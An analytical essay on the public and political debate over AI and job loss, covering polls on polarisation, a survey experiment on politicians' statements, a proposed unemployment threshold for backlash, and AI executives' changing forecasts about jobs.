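The Brookings commentary "We should all be Luddites" treats the Luddites as respectable predecessors, though their name is usually an insult. The history largely supports this view, because wages lagged far behind output for decades during early industrialisation and the Luddites had reason to expect to lose by it. But a writer can benefit from the word's ambiguity today. The title suggests breaking machines, while the text recommends labour protections that many optimists could accept. The commentary also leaves out the later generations who gained from cheap cloth.

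Another historical comparison is with enclosure, in which English landowners, with Parliament's help, fenced off common land where villagers had grazed their animals. The comparison fits AI training fairly well, because companies took writing and pictures that people had shared openly and now charge for access to the result. It fits job loss less well, because a clerk's job was never common property and the employer could end it before AI existed.

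Calling AI theft raises a similar problem. McGovan (2026), in *The real climate impact of AI goes beyond resource consumption*, writes that language models steal work from artists. A company that copies a painting doesn't deprive the owner of it, as a thief would, but it may take the painter's customers. That can do serious harm and may be illegal, but calling it stealing treats both as already established.

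Critics also attack their opponents' motives. *Another Attack on Degrowth*, from the newsletter Degrowth Is the Answer, treats criticism in the *Financial Times* and *The Economist* as proof that both fear the idea. This claim can't be disproved, since silence from the same papers would look like suppression. Parrique accuses Burn-Murdoch of "laundering" a finding and compares the column to a mosquito on an elephant, but he also checks the studies, and readers can judge that part regardless of anyone's motives. Opponents of degrowth often attack motives too. *Growth dependence is an unsustainable design choice*, an article by the bank Triodos, notes that the economic historian Joel Mokyr classes degrowth with populism and technophobia as behaviour driven by loss aversion before he addresses any argument for it.

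Some critics of AI use language as extreme as Andreessen's "murder". *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022) called AI "a technology for managing social murder", and the organisers of the December campaign say on Common Dreams that they are resisting a drive by "Big Tech oligarchs" to push societies into "collapse and submission". McQuillan has real cases in mind, such as governments using data to cut off welfare payments. But his phrase covers every use of AI, so it does not distinguish these systems from uses such as spell-checking.

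Critics have a stronger case when they reject the idea that AI is inevitable. Green European Journal's *A Socio-Ecological Vision for AI* lists this idea among three myths of "AI futurism", along with the beliefs that technology alone can solve our deepest problems and that AI will surpass human intelligence. Yet O'Neill and colleagues write that human-level AI "is coming" and project, as an accelerationist could, that by 2030 AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. They extrapolated the figure from a trend in the difficulty of tasks that models can complete, and they admit that it may not apply to real-world work.

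Refusing to use AI can become a virtue in itself. *Sower*, the magazine that published McGovan's article, promises that it never uses generative AI and asks readers to subscribe "to support human work". The promise means that the magazine pays an illustrator, but it also works as advertising and can turn a question about consequences into one about character. *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (Cecile, 2026), by a programmer who shares many of the critics' fears, describes friends bitterly divided over AI and argues that nobody can uninvent it or boycott it out of existence. An insurance company that refuses chatbots on its own may only lose customers to cheaper rivals. McQuillan proposes collective refusal, and a union that covers the whole industry could block chatbots even though no single clerk could.

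### Whether AI can fail and still take jobs

Critics often say both that AI doesn't work and that it will take people's jobs. *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing* (McQuillan, 2025) argues both that AI degrades labour and that it fails to deliver. The two criticisms seem to conflict, since workers should have nothing to fear from software that can't do their jobs.

The critics reply that employers can replace workers with something worse. McQuillan cites the Department of Government Efficiency, which the second Trump administration set up to cut spending. Its staff used a language model to help review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days, and labelled the ones to cancel as "munchable". McQuillan argues that the model could not understand how medical services depend on one another, but that this hardly mattered to people who had already decided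 to cut.

A private company can have a similar incentive. Suppose clerks at the insurance company cost $5 per message and resolve 900 of every 1,000, while a chatbot costs 50 cents per message and resolves 600. Replacing the clerks saves $4,500 per 1,000 messages and leaves 300 more unresolved. The company gains if each extra failure costs it less than $15 (4,500 / 300). If customers can't easily switch insurers, a failure may cost the company much less than that, because the customers bear most of the loss.

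The two claims are compatible when the buyer of the software doesn't suffer from its mistakes, but harder to reconcile when mistakes are expensive or customers can leave. The general claim that AI doesn't work is no longer credible. O'Neill and colleagues themselves note that AI matches or exceeds the average person at reading comprehension and competition mathematics.

The reply also creates a problem for the degrowth-leaning argument as a whole, because work-sharing depends on AI that raises output per hour. If the chatbot only does a worse job for less money, the owners save money but output does not rise, and a 32-hour week would mean even fewer answered messages. Critics who think AI is mostly a cheap substitute would do better to ask for measures that make bad service expensive, such as a legal right to reach a human being or compensation for claims that a machine wrongly refuses.

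## Whether the public is as divided as the debate

Accelerationists want AI to develop as fast as possible, and some of their critics want communities to be able to refuse it altogether. In 2026 polls, only 1% or 2% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly. Most thought it was developing too fast, but large majorities in both parties also saw benefits in it.

### What polarisation means

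Opinion is polarised when it gathers at two opposed ends, and an average can't show whether it has. In the Axios and CivicScience poll that Berkowitz reported, American sentiment about AI scored 42 out of 100. The score would be 42 if everyone were mildly negative, but also if the country were polarised, with half scoring 4 and the other half 80.

A gap between parties is different from a division in the public as a whole. If every Democrat scored 39 and every Republican 45, the parties would differ but nobody would be near either end of the scale. The country could also split into two hostile halves without any gap between the parties, if each half had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

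A third notion is sorting, in which people's opinions on separate issues line up until almost everyone fits one of two groups. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warn that sorting makes conflicts more destructive. It leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who belong to one group but can vouch for the other on a particular point. In the dispute over jobs, a surprising validator could be an investor in AI who supports longer notice of layoffs, or a union official who likes using chatbots.

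### Why the debate sounds more divided

People with strong opinions are more likely to voice them. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans in May. About 8% strongly agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 13% strongly disagreed, and the other 79% took a milder position or none. If the 21% with strong views were ten times as likely as others to post about AI, they would write (21 × 10) / (21 × 10 + 79), or 73%, of the posts, and a reader could easily conclude that most people feel strongly.

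The debate also has more than two sides. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems, and over 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who worry about AI objected that the letter distracted attention from harms the industry was already causing. Commentators came to speak of an "ethics" camp and a "safety" camp.

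Bristow and colleagues accept that the two groups differ, mainly in how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI. But they point out that both groups distrust AI companies, blame competition between those companies for much of the harm, and support many of the same regulations. They also list disagreements that cut across the camps, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful tasks and whether AI companies have too much power. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and two camps describe only two of them. But Bristow and colleagues don't count how many people hold each combination, so researchers could still be more clearly divided into the two camps than the paper suggests.

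*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) distinguishes three groups and analyses one text from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that AI could exterminate humanity and wants governments to be able to halt its development worldwide. Andreessen, in his manifesto, leaves the future to entrepreneurs and markets. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to shape the technology that affects them, and to be free to decide that nobody should build it.

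Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. That seems too strong, since a warning like "The boat will sink unless we bail" assumes that people can act. Comparing one manifesto per group probably exaggerates how far apart the groups' members are, because organisations write manifestos to rally supporters.

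### Two questions instead of one line

A single scale from optimist to pessimist combines the question of how much change AI will bring with the question of whether that change will be good. Several well-known people are hard to place on the scale because their answer to one question suggests optimism and their answer to the other suggests pessimism.

| Who | How much will AI change? | Will the change be good? |
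|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Enormously, within years | Potentially very good, with severe risks |
| Jensen Huang | A great deal, but without mass job loss | Yes |
| Aaron Bastani | Enormously | Yes, if the public owns the machines |
| Dan McQuillan | Less than promised, but with serious damage | No |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | A great deal, but more slowly | It could be, if institutions reform |

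Amodei looks like a pessimist when he warns of 10–20% unemployment and like an optimist when he predicts a century of progress within a few years, but both are forecasts of very large change. Huang, who seems to be his opposite on jobs, disagrees with him mainly about how many AI will eliminate, and neither says that mass unemployment would be welcome.

Bastani, a British left-wing writer, argued in his 2019 book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* that automation and cheap solar power could provide plenty for everyone under common ownership. He shares Andreessen's hopes for abundance but rejects his faith in markets. Averaging these views on a single scale from optimism to pessimism would place Bastani in the middle, next to people who expect AI to make little difference.

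Even the first question combines how capable AI is with how large its effects will be. McQuillan has a low opinion of what AI can do but still expects it to have large effects.

Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, accuses the left more generally of hating, mocking and ignoring AI at the same time. Hating and mocking AI are compatible, as McQuillan's position shows, but ignoring it is harder to justify for anyone who thinks the harm is serious. The charge doesn't fit the whole left, however, since Sanders has made AI one of his main subjects.

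### The missing quadrant

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead classify views by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between what AI can do and what it changes. They place many AI chief executives in the quadrant they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. They place themselves in the neglected quadrant that takes both seriously.

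They expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They still expect substantial effects. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that even electricity and the internet were "normal" technologies as they use the term. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, summarises their example from medicine, in which AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. The useful question is therefore whether people can redesign the trials.

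The difference matters to workers. Suppose a chatbot can do all the work of the insurance company's clerks today, but the company needs six years to rewrite its procedures and satisfy regulators. If a tenth of the remaining clerks leave voluntarily each year and nobody replaces them, 53% (0.9⁶) are left when the chatbot replaces them. The company ends up with as few clerks as if it had switched overnight, but it dismisses about half as many people.

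Bottlenecks may protect workers less than this suggests, because a new insurer that starts without clerks has no old procedures to rewrite and can take customers from the slower company. The map also doesn't show whether the change is good. Kapoor and colleagues hope for broad benefits, but a pessimist could agree with them about the potential and the bottlenecks and expect the damage to arrive slowly.

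### Where ordinary people fall

Polls rarely ask both how much AI will affect people and whether the effect will be good or bad. One exception is a survey YouGov (2026) conducted for *The Economist* from May 29 to June 1. It covered 1,604 adult citizens and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). Asked how much AI would affect their lives, 19% said a great deal, 33% some, 26% a little and 12% not at all. In the same survey, 37% expected AI to affect them positively and 35% negatively.

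Republicans were more hopeful than Democrats, with 46% expecting a positive effect on their lives and 28% a negative one. But they were also more likely to expect little or no effect. A single scale from pessimism to optimism would count Republicans as the more optimistic party, when many of them may just think AI has little to do with them. The totals don't show whether the hopeful Republicans are the ones who expect large effects.

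Most Americans also see AI as both risky and beneficial. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84.2% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society and 84.2% considered it at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 68% (84.2 + 84.2 − 100) must have given both answers. The same calculation gives at least 59% for Democrats and 63% for independents. "Somewhat" is a low bar, but someone who expects both new medicines and mass layoffs is not undecided. A single scale from pessimism to optimism would put that person in the same place as someone who expects neither. The same would happen to the large ambivalent group in the Swedish survey.

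### An experiment with politicians' statements

Opinion might become more polarised once politicians campaign on AI. Battiston and colleagues tested this between October 10 and November 4, 2024, with 3,979 people in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy. The samples matched each country's adults in age, gender and region, though they leaned slightly young and left-wing.

At the start of the survey, about 66% of participants expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within five years, and 24% expected an increase. But when they described the effects of automation and AI on work in their own words, only 37% were pessimistic. Another 23% saw both good and bad effects, 11% were optimistic, and 29% gave no usable opinion. Many people who predict job losses when asked for a number apparently don't have a settled view.

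Then 3,304 randomly chosen participants read nothing, while the others read one of three short statements from a fictitious politician with no party. The optimistic politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted profits for "tech tycoons", fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the outcome uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

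Among people who had read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The statements changed the answers as follows:

| Change in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mention job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
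| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement had the largest effect on opinion, but it didn't make people more willing to act. The optimistic and balanced statements made people slightly less willing, mainly those who had no clear opinion beforehand. The drop was about 5 points for both statements in the United States and between 1 and 3 points in Germany and Italy, where it could be due to chance. The optimistic statement may have reassured people, and the balanced one may have left them unsure what to ask for.

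All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps any statement about AI reminds people that the government could do something about it.

The statements mostly weakened the beliefs people already held. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among those who had been optimistic. An optimist and a pessimist who each heard the opposing statement would therefore end up closer together. Part of this effect is unavoidable, because people who already worry about job losses can't start worrying about them.

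A real campaign would probably divide people more than the experiment did. The researchers assigned the speeches at random, whereas voters mostly listen to politicians they already like, and party labels might lead them to take sides. Some groups also responded differently. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Older people vote in large numbers, so their response could matter to a campaign.

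Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found that the effects on policy views had disappeared. In the meantime, the American election had taken place and the German government had fallen, so participants had heard many other political messages.

### How the researchers measured polarisation

Battiston and colleagues used a simple index:

polarisation = 4 × optimistic share × pessimistic share

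The index is 1 if half the people are at each end, and 0 if either end is empty. In the group given no statement, 45% were willing to sign a petition. Of the whole group, 17% chose the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. The index for those willing to sign is therefore 4 × (12/45) × (17/45), or 0.40. Compared with this group, the balanced statement lowered the index by 0.095 and the optimistic one by 0.037, while the pessimistic one raised it by 0.013.

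Only about 320 people, or 3% of all participants, went on to sign on the website. Of these, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one, which gives an index of 0.17. The index fell because optimists were less likely to follow through, not because the two sides moved closer together. Compared with people who had merely been willing to sign, the pessimists' share barely changed, from 38% to 36%, while the optimists' share fell from 27% to 12%. In the later survey, even people who had chosen the optimistic petition expected the others to be more popular, which may have discouraged optimists from signing.

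The index also leaves out everyone who wouldn't sign a petition. Counting them lowers it from 0.40 to 0.08 (4 × 0.12 × 0.17). The petitions were also fairly similar. The pessimistic one asked politicians to protect workers and ensure a fair transition, and the balanced one asked for the same along with support for innovation. No petition called for banning AI or abolishing all regulation, so the experiment can't show how many people would have signed one that did.

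### Which questions divide Americans

The same formula gives a rough comparison of recent polls, including an earlier survey for *The Economist*, from May 9 to 11, in which YouGov (2026) found twice as many pessimists as optimists about AI's long-term effect on society. The shares below are of all respondents, including those who were neutral or unsure.

| Subject | Favourable end | Unfavourable end | Index |
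|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre in one's community (YouGov, June) | 24% support | 60% oppose | 0.58 |
| Whether benefits outweigh risks (Verasight, May) | 35% agree | 37% disagree | 0.52 |
| Effect on one's own life (YouGov, June) | 37% positive | 35% negative | 0.52 |
| Long-term effect on society (YouGov, May) | 25% optimistic | 51% pessimistic | 0.51 |
| Effect on the economy (YouGov, June) | 17% positive | 41% negative | 0.28 |
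| AI in daily life (Pew, in Roser) | 9% more excited | 52% more concerned | 0.19 |
| Number of jobs (Pew, June) | 5% more | 71% fewer | 0.14 |
| Speed of development (YouGov, June) | 1% too slow | 65% too fast | 0.03 |

Americans are divided about whether AI is good overall and whether it will be good for them. They are much less divided about jobs, and hardly at all about speed. The index counts mild and strong answers alike, so a high value doesn't mean people feel strongly. Counting only the strong answers in Verasight's survey lowers its index from 0.52 to 0.04 (4 × 0.08 × 0.13).

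Poll results on the speed of AI's advance have been consistent all year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, with 2% answering "too slowly". YouGov's figures for "too fast" were 71% in May, 65% in June and, in another YouGov poll, 63% in July. The May figure isn't directly comparable with the later two, because the three answers in May add up to 100%, while about a tenth of respondents in June and July gave none of them. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share was 71% in May, 74% in June (65/88) and 71% in July (63/89). These shares are practically the same, given that the May poll had 1,549 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points (The Economist/YouGov, 2026).

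Accelerationists, if defined as people who want AI to develop faster than it does now, are therefore very rare. They made up 1% of the June poll, or about 16 respondents. The same share of all American adults would still be nearly three million people, enough for a lively movement online. The industry's lobbyists only need to prevent a slowdown rather than win support for more speed, and the 22% who thought the pace was about right might support them.

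CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI to slow down but not to stop. Most of them also aren't "doomers" in the strict sense. In YouGov's June survey, only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but people can be concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely.

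In the same survey, 65% agreed with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine. Since 65% also thought AI was advancing too quickly, at least 30% (65 + 65 − 100) expressed both views. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read out, so the share who firmly believe both may be smaller. But the two views are compatible, and neither camp in the debate represents people who hold both.

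### How far the parties differ

The Associated Press's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported in October that worries about AI cross party lines. This is clearly true of worries about speed, since majorities of both parties answered "too fast" in May, June and July. The share was higher among Democrats than Republicans by 9 points in May, 5 in June and 12 in July. With perhaps 500 people from each party in a poll, chance alone could move the gap by about 6 points, so these figures don't show that it is growing.

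The parties differ more about how serious the risks are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered them very serious, a gap of 24 points between Democrats and Republicans. In the Wisconsin survey two months earlier, the parties were only one point apart on whether AI was at least somewhat risky. The gap may have grown over the summer, but the wording could explain most of the difference, because people who agree that a risk exists can still disagree about its size.

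A 24-point gap still doesn't divide the country into two party camps. In a poll with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans who call the risks very serious would form a group that is 65% Democratic (53 / (53 + 29)). Guessing that someone in this group is a Democrat would be wrong about a third of the time.

AI may also divide the parties less than comparable subjects do. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, which presents a 2025 poll by the University of Chicago's energy institute, found Democrats more concerned than Republicans about the environmental effects of every industry it covered, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. In YouGov's June survey, majorities of both parties (64% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans) opposed having a data centre built in their community.

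### Whether anxiety has become backlash

Public concern doesn't necessarily lead to political action. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford who writes the newsletter Free Systems, argued in May 2026 that Americans were anxious about AI but that a backlash had not begun. He defines a backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies, not just negative feelings. His reasons are that voters don't rank AI among their most important issues, politicians aren't proposing radical measures, and the parties disagree about what to do.

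Hall supports the second reason with a collection of state bills on AI from the previous three years. Most concerned immediate problems such as children's safety. The bills on work were modest. Democrats mainly wanted to limit surveillance and automated hiring and firing decisions, while Republicans preferred to collect data and plan for changes in the workforce. None of them was designed to deal with the mass displacement that some AI executives predict.

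The third reason is weaker, because one party could produce a backlash alone by winning an election on a punitive programme. But Hall is probably right that agreement in polls depends partly on vague questions, and that parties would divide over specific policies if they debated them.

The experiment by Battiston and colleagues offers some support for the distinction between anxiety and backlash. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. However, the link came at the end of a long survey, and signers had to give their names publicly. The experiment had no petition on another subject for comparison, so it isn't clear whether 3% is low. Violence against AI leaders is no better as a measure of backlash, since one person can carry out an attack alone.

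Data centres are the hardest case for Hall. A moratorium on building them is a punitive policy, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced one in the House a few weeks after his essay. Hall suggests, following the commentator Matthew Yglesias, that people oppose data centres more because they don't want large buildings nearby than because of AI. YouGov's June survey allows a rough test of this. It found that 60% opposed a data centre in their community, but also that 48% thought new ones were bad for the country, while 22% thought they were good for it. Most of the opposition therefore seems to be about more than location, though it may concern electricity bills rather than jobs.

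Still, only nine of the House's 435 members co-sponsored the bill. It is fair to say that a backlash has begun among campaigners and in some communities but isn't yet a force in national politics. Hall's claim is well supported on job loss in particular.

### The two-point threshold

Hall predicts that the real backlash will come if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points, from November's 4.0% to 6% or more, and there is a clear public narrative that AI is to blame. He calls the two-point figure arbitrary, but explains that past elections suggest the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, and that Trump would have lost the 2024 election with two points less.

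This reasoning estimates when unemployment could change who wins an election, not when voters will demand action against AI. They might punish the president and leave the AI companies alone. The threshold also depends on how close the election is. Had Trump won by twice as much, the same method would have given a higher threshold, even though workers would have been just as angry. Hall acknowledges that the estimates come from periods when unemployment usually rose as the economy shrank. He is predicting the politics of an economy that grows while jobs disappear, which has little precedent.

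The unemployment rate may also be the wrong measure. In the rapid scenario of the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030. If AI causes half of that fall and unemployment stays at 4%, the share of adults in work drops by about 1.7 percentage points (1.75 × 0.96). If unemployment instead rises by two points and participation stays the same, the share drops by only 1.3 points (62.6 × 0.02). The first case involves a larger loss of work, but it would not bring the country any closer to Hall's threshold because unemployment would not rise.

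Job losses could matter politically well before they show up in national figures. Hall himself cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the economy by how people similar to themselves are doing. If unemployment rose by ten points among recent graduates and others who together made up 5% of the labour force, the national rate would rise by only half a point. But many of their parents, friends and classmates would know about it, and some would vote accordingly.

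The second half of Hall's condition may already be partly in place, since 27% of young adults told Generation Lab that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. This belief has not produced a mass movement while unemployment is low, which fits his view that a narrative isn't enough without actual job losses.

A recession would be a poor test of Hall's prediction. If Goldman's economists are right that companies save their AI layoffs for a downturn, unemployment could easily rise by two points, but voters could also blame the recession itself. A rise while the economy was growing would be more informative. Almost any outcome could seem to confirm the prediction unless someone decides beforehand what counts as a clear narrative and a real backlash, for instance one voter in ten naming AI as the country's main problem, or a punitive bill passing one chamber of Congress.

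## What AI companies have said about job loss, and why

Hall thinks a backlash needs a clear public narrative that AI is to blame for lost jobs. The companies that build AI supplied much of that narrative, and in 2026 several of their leaders began to retract it. Critics have accused them of self-interest both in promoting the narrative and in retracting it.

### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he and others expected companies to stop advertising new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally hand the remaining work to AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. Amodei said AI companies had a duty to be honest about this, and that most of the workers at risk had no idea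 it was coming.

The two numbers are hard to reconcile. Unemployment was a little above 4% at the time, so about 6% of the labour force would have to lose their jobs for it to reach 10%. Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would cause that only if such jobs made up 12% of all jobs, assuming nobody who lost one found other work or stopped looking. For unemployment to reach 20%, they would have to make up 32%. Entry-level office workers can hardly be nearly a third of the American workforce, so the upper figure implies heavy losses among experienced or manual workers too.

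Amodei also said "could" and gave no probability, which makes his forecast hard to refute. The forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030, so low unemployment in late 2026 rules out only the earliest dates.

Amodei's tone then changed several times. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) rejected "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI's risks. But he also called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass without work or with very low wages, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. In May he sounded more hopeful, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive.

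That is a smaller retreat from the original warning than it sounds, because everyone keeps their job only if demand also grows tenfold. The hopeful version and the warning can therefore be based on the same view of what AI will do and different guesses about demand.

In a June essay, Amodei wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, notes that he did not want to be a prophet of doom and spent most of the essay on what governments should do.

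A month later Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that the company's research showed no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers, and he did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg sees a sharp tension between the two men. Some of it comes from their different time frames, since McCrory was writing about the past and the next twelve months, while Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. But if AI were already a general substitute for labour, McCrory should have found some difference between exposed workers and others.

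Amodei has continued to discuss job loss since September 2026. *Jeff Bezos predicts AI could let families live on one paycheck* (Murray-Sterzel, 2026) contrasted Amodei's warning of a rough transition with Bezos's optimism. On November 25, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported that Amodei thought AI could replace some entry-level office jobs within five years. If he was counting from that month, his forecast now ends in 2031 rather than 2030. On December 7, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* reported his view that employment risks could limit how fast the United States introduces AI, although he opposed a pause by the American industry alone.

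### Suleyman's tasks and Altman's intuitions

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said at Davos in 2024 that AI models "are fundamentally labor-replacing tools". In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) changed "most tasks" to all white-collar work in its headline.

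By June he was correcting that impression. According to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*, he told The Verge that he had said tasks, not jobs, and that a role need not disappear when software takes over parts of it. He did say "tasks", and the distinction is sound, but accountants who are told that a machine will do most of their work within 18 months are likely to worry about their jobs.

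On October 6 Suleyman went further and cited an estimate by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu that AI will replace only about 5% of human work in ten years. Acemoglu thinks AI could technically automate about 20% but expects companies to adopt it slowly, according to *10年内仅5%* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). He says tools that do well in the laboratory do worse in practice, where engineers spend a lot of time fixing AI-written code.

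The difference between tasks and jobs doesn't reconcile this with Suleyman's February forecast. Even if white-collar jobs make up only a third of all work, automating more than half of their tasks within 18 months would automate more than a sixth (about 17%) of all work, over three times what Acemoglu expects in ten years. The two forecasts are compatible only if Suleyman meant what AI would be able to do rather than what companies would use it for, and "fully automated" is an odd way to put that.

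In December Suleyman talked mostly about wealth. He told Axios that the average person would live like a Western millionaire within a decade, but that inequality would worsen for five to ten years before the gains spread. Ten years is a long wait for someone who has just lost a salary. *Microsoft’s AI chief doesn’t believe in trickle-down economics* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Suleyman expects AI to make living cheaper by turning intelligence into a commodity. He had moved from discussing jobs to discussing prices, as Andreessen does when interviewers press him on full automation.

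Sam Altman of OpenAI used to speak bluntly about job loss. In 2015 he said his job was "to help people destroy jobs", and in 2023 he told *The Atlantic* that jobs would definitely go away, "full stop", and complained that many of his colleagues pretended otherwise. On May 26, 2026, he said he was "delighted to be wrong" at a conference held by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, one of the companies that had announced AI was replacing some of their jobs. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, though he added that this might still happen.

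Altman explained his change of mind by saying that he had let an AI answer some of his messages under the name "Sam's AI" and discovered how much people care about dealing with a person. People may well care about that when they write to the head of OpenAI, but a customer who wants an insurance company to reset a password probably doesn't mind who does it. His experience is therefore poor evidence about the jobs most at risk.

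Sam Altman was less reassuring in October. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) reports that he told Stanford business students AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of today's jobs, at least as people do them now. He thought this would take longer than many expect, and advised the students to start companies. That advice is reasonable for Stanford business students but of limited use to many other workers.

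### The attack on Altman's home and Lehane's appeal

In April 2026 a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to San Francisco and allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Investigators found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would exterminate humanity and threatened murder, according to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*. Separately, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres.

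That month Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He criticised both "doomers" with a dark view of humanity and people who promise a life of leisure in beach houses. He said the industry needed to explain why AI would be "really good" for people and their families.

Angelo presents the attack alongside Amodei's and Suleyman's forecasts, as if warnings about jobs had led to it, but nothing in the account of the manifesto suggests that. The suspect feared extinction, the Indiana gunman apparently objected to a data centre, and most of the public worries about work and money. Altman's higher estimate of office employment will not reassure someone who fears that AI will kill everyone. Some people on social media cheered the attack, but comments such as "Finally some good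 news on my feed" don't show which of these fears, if any, their writers had.

Lehane's appeal also mixes accuracy with promotion. A year earlier he had said it was important to "be straight up" about groups of workers AI might displace. Responsible talk could mean giving dates, probabilities and reasons. That would sometimes make the message gloomier, and it is different from persuading people that a product will be good for them.

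### Are the warnings marketing?

When Amodei made his forecast he already knew the usual reply, which he summed up as "You're just hyping it up." Spelled out, the charge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who warns that AI will replace workers implies that AI is good enough to do their work.
2. Investors and business customers pay more for a product if they believe that.
3. The warning costs the speaker little.
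4. So AI leaders would warn of job loss whether or not they expected it, and their warnings tell us nothing.

The first premise is clearly right, and the second is plausible. Suppose the insurance company pays 100 clerks $40,000 a year each. Software that makes them 10% more productive saves the wages of about nine clerks (100 − 100/1.1), or $364,000 a year. Software that replaces them all saves $4 million a year, so its maker can charge up to eleven times as much. Angelo suggests that warnings like Amodei's may help justify the high valuations of AI companies. Amodei also spent the day of his Axios interview on stage promoting what his new models could do.

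The third premise is the weak one, because a warning of mass unemployment gives governments a reason to regulate and tax the company that issues it, and makes ordinary people hostile. Gizmodo links fear for jobs to AI's unpopularity and to the local campaigns that have stopped data centres, which the companies need in order to grow. Rivals also attacked the warnings. Altman said in Sydney that he did not expect the jobs apocalypse that "some of the companies in our space" talk about, and Jensen Huang complained that doomers would scare young people out of software engineering and leave the country short of engineers.

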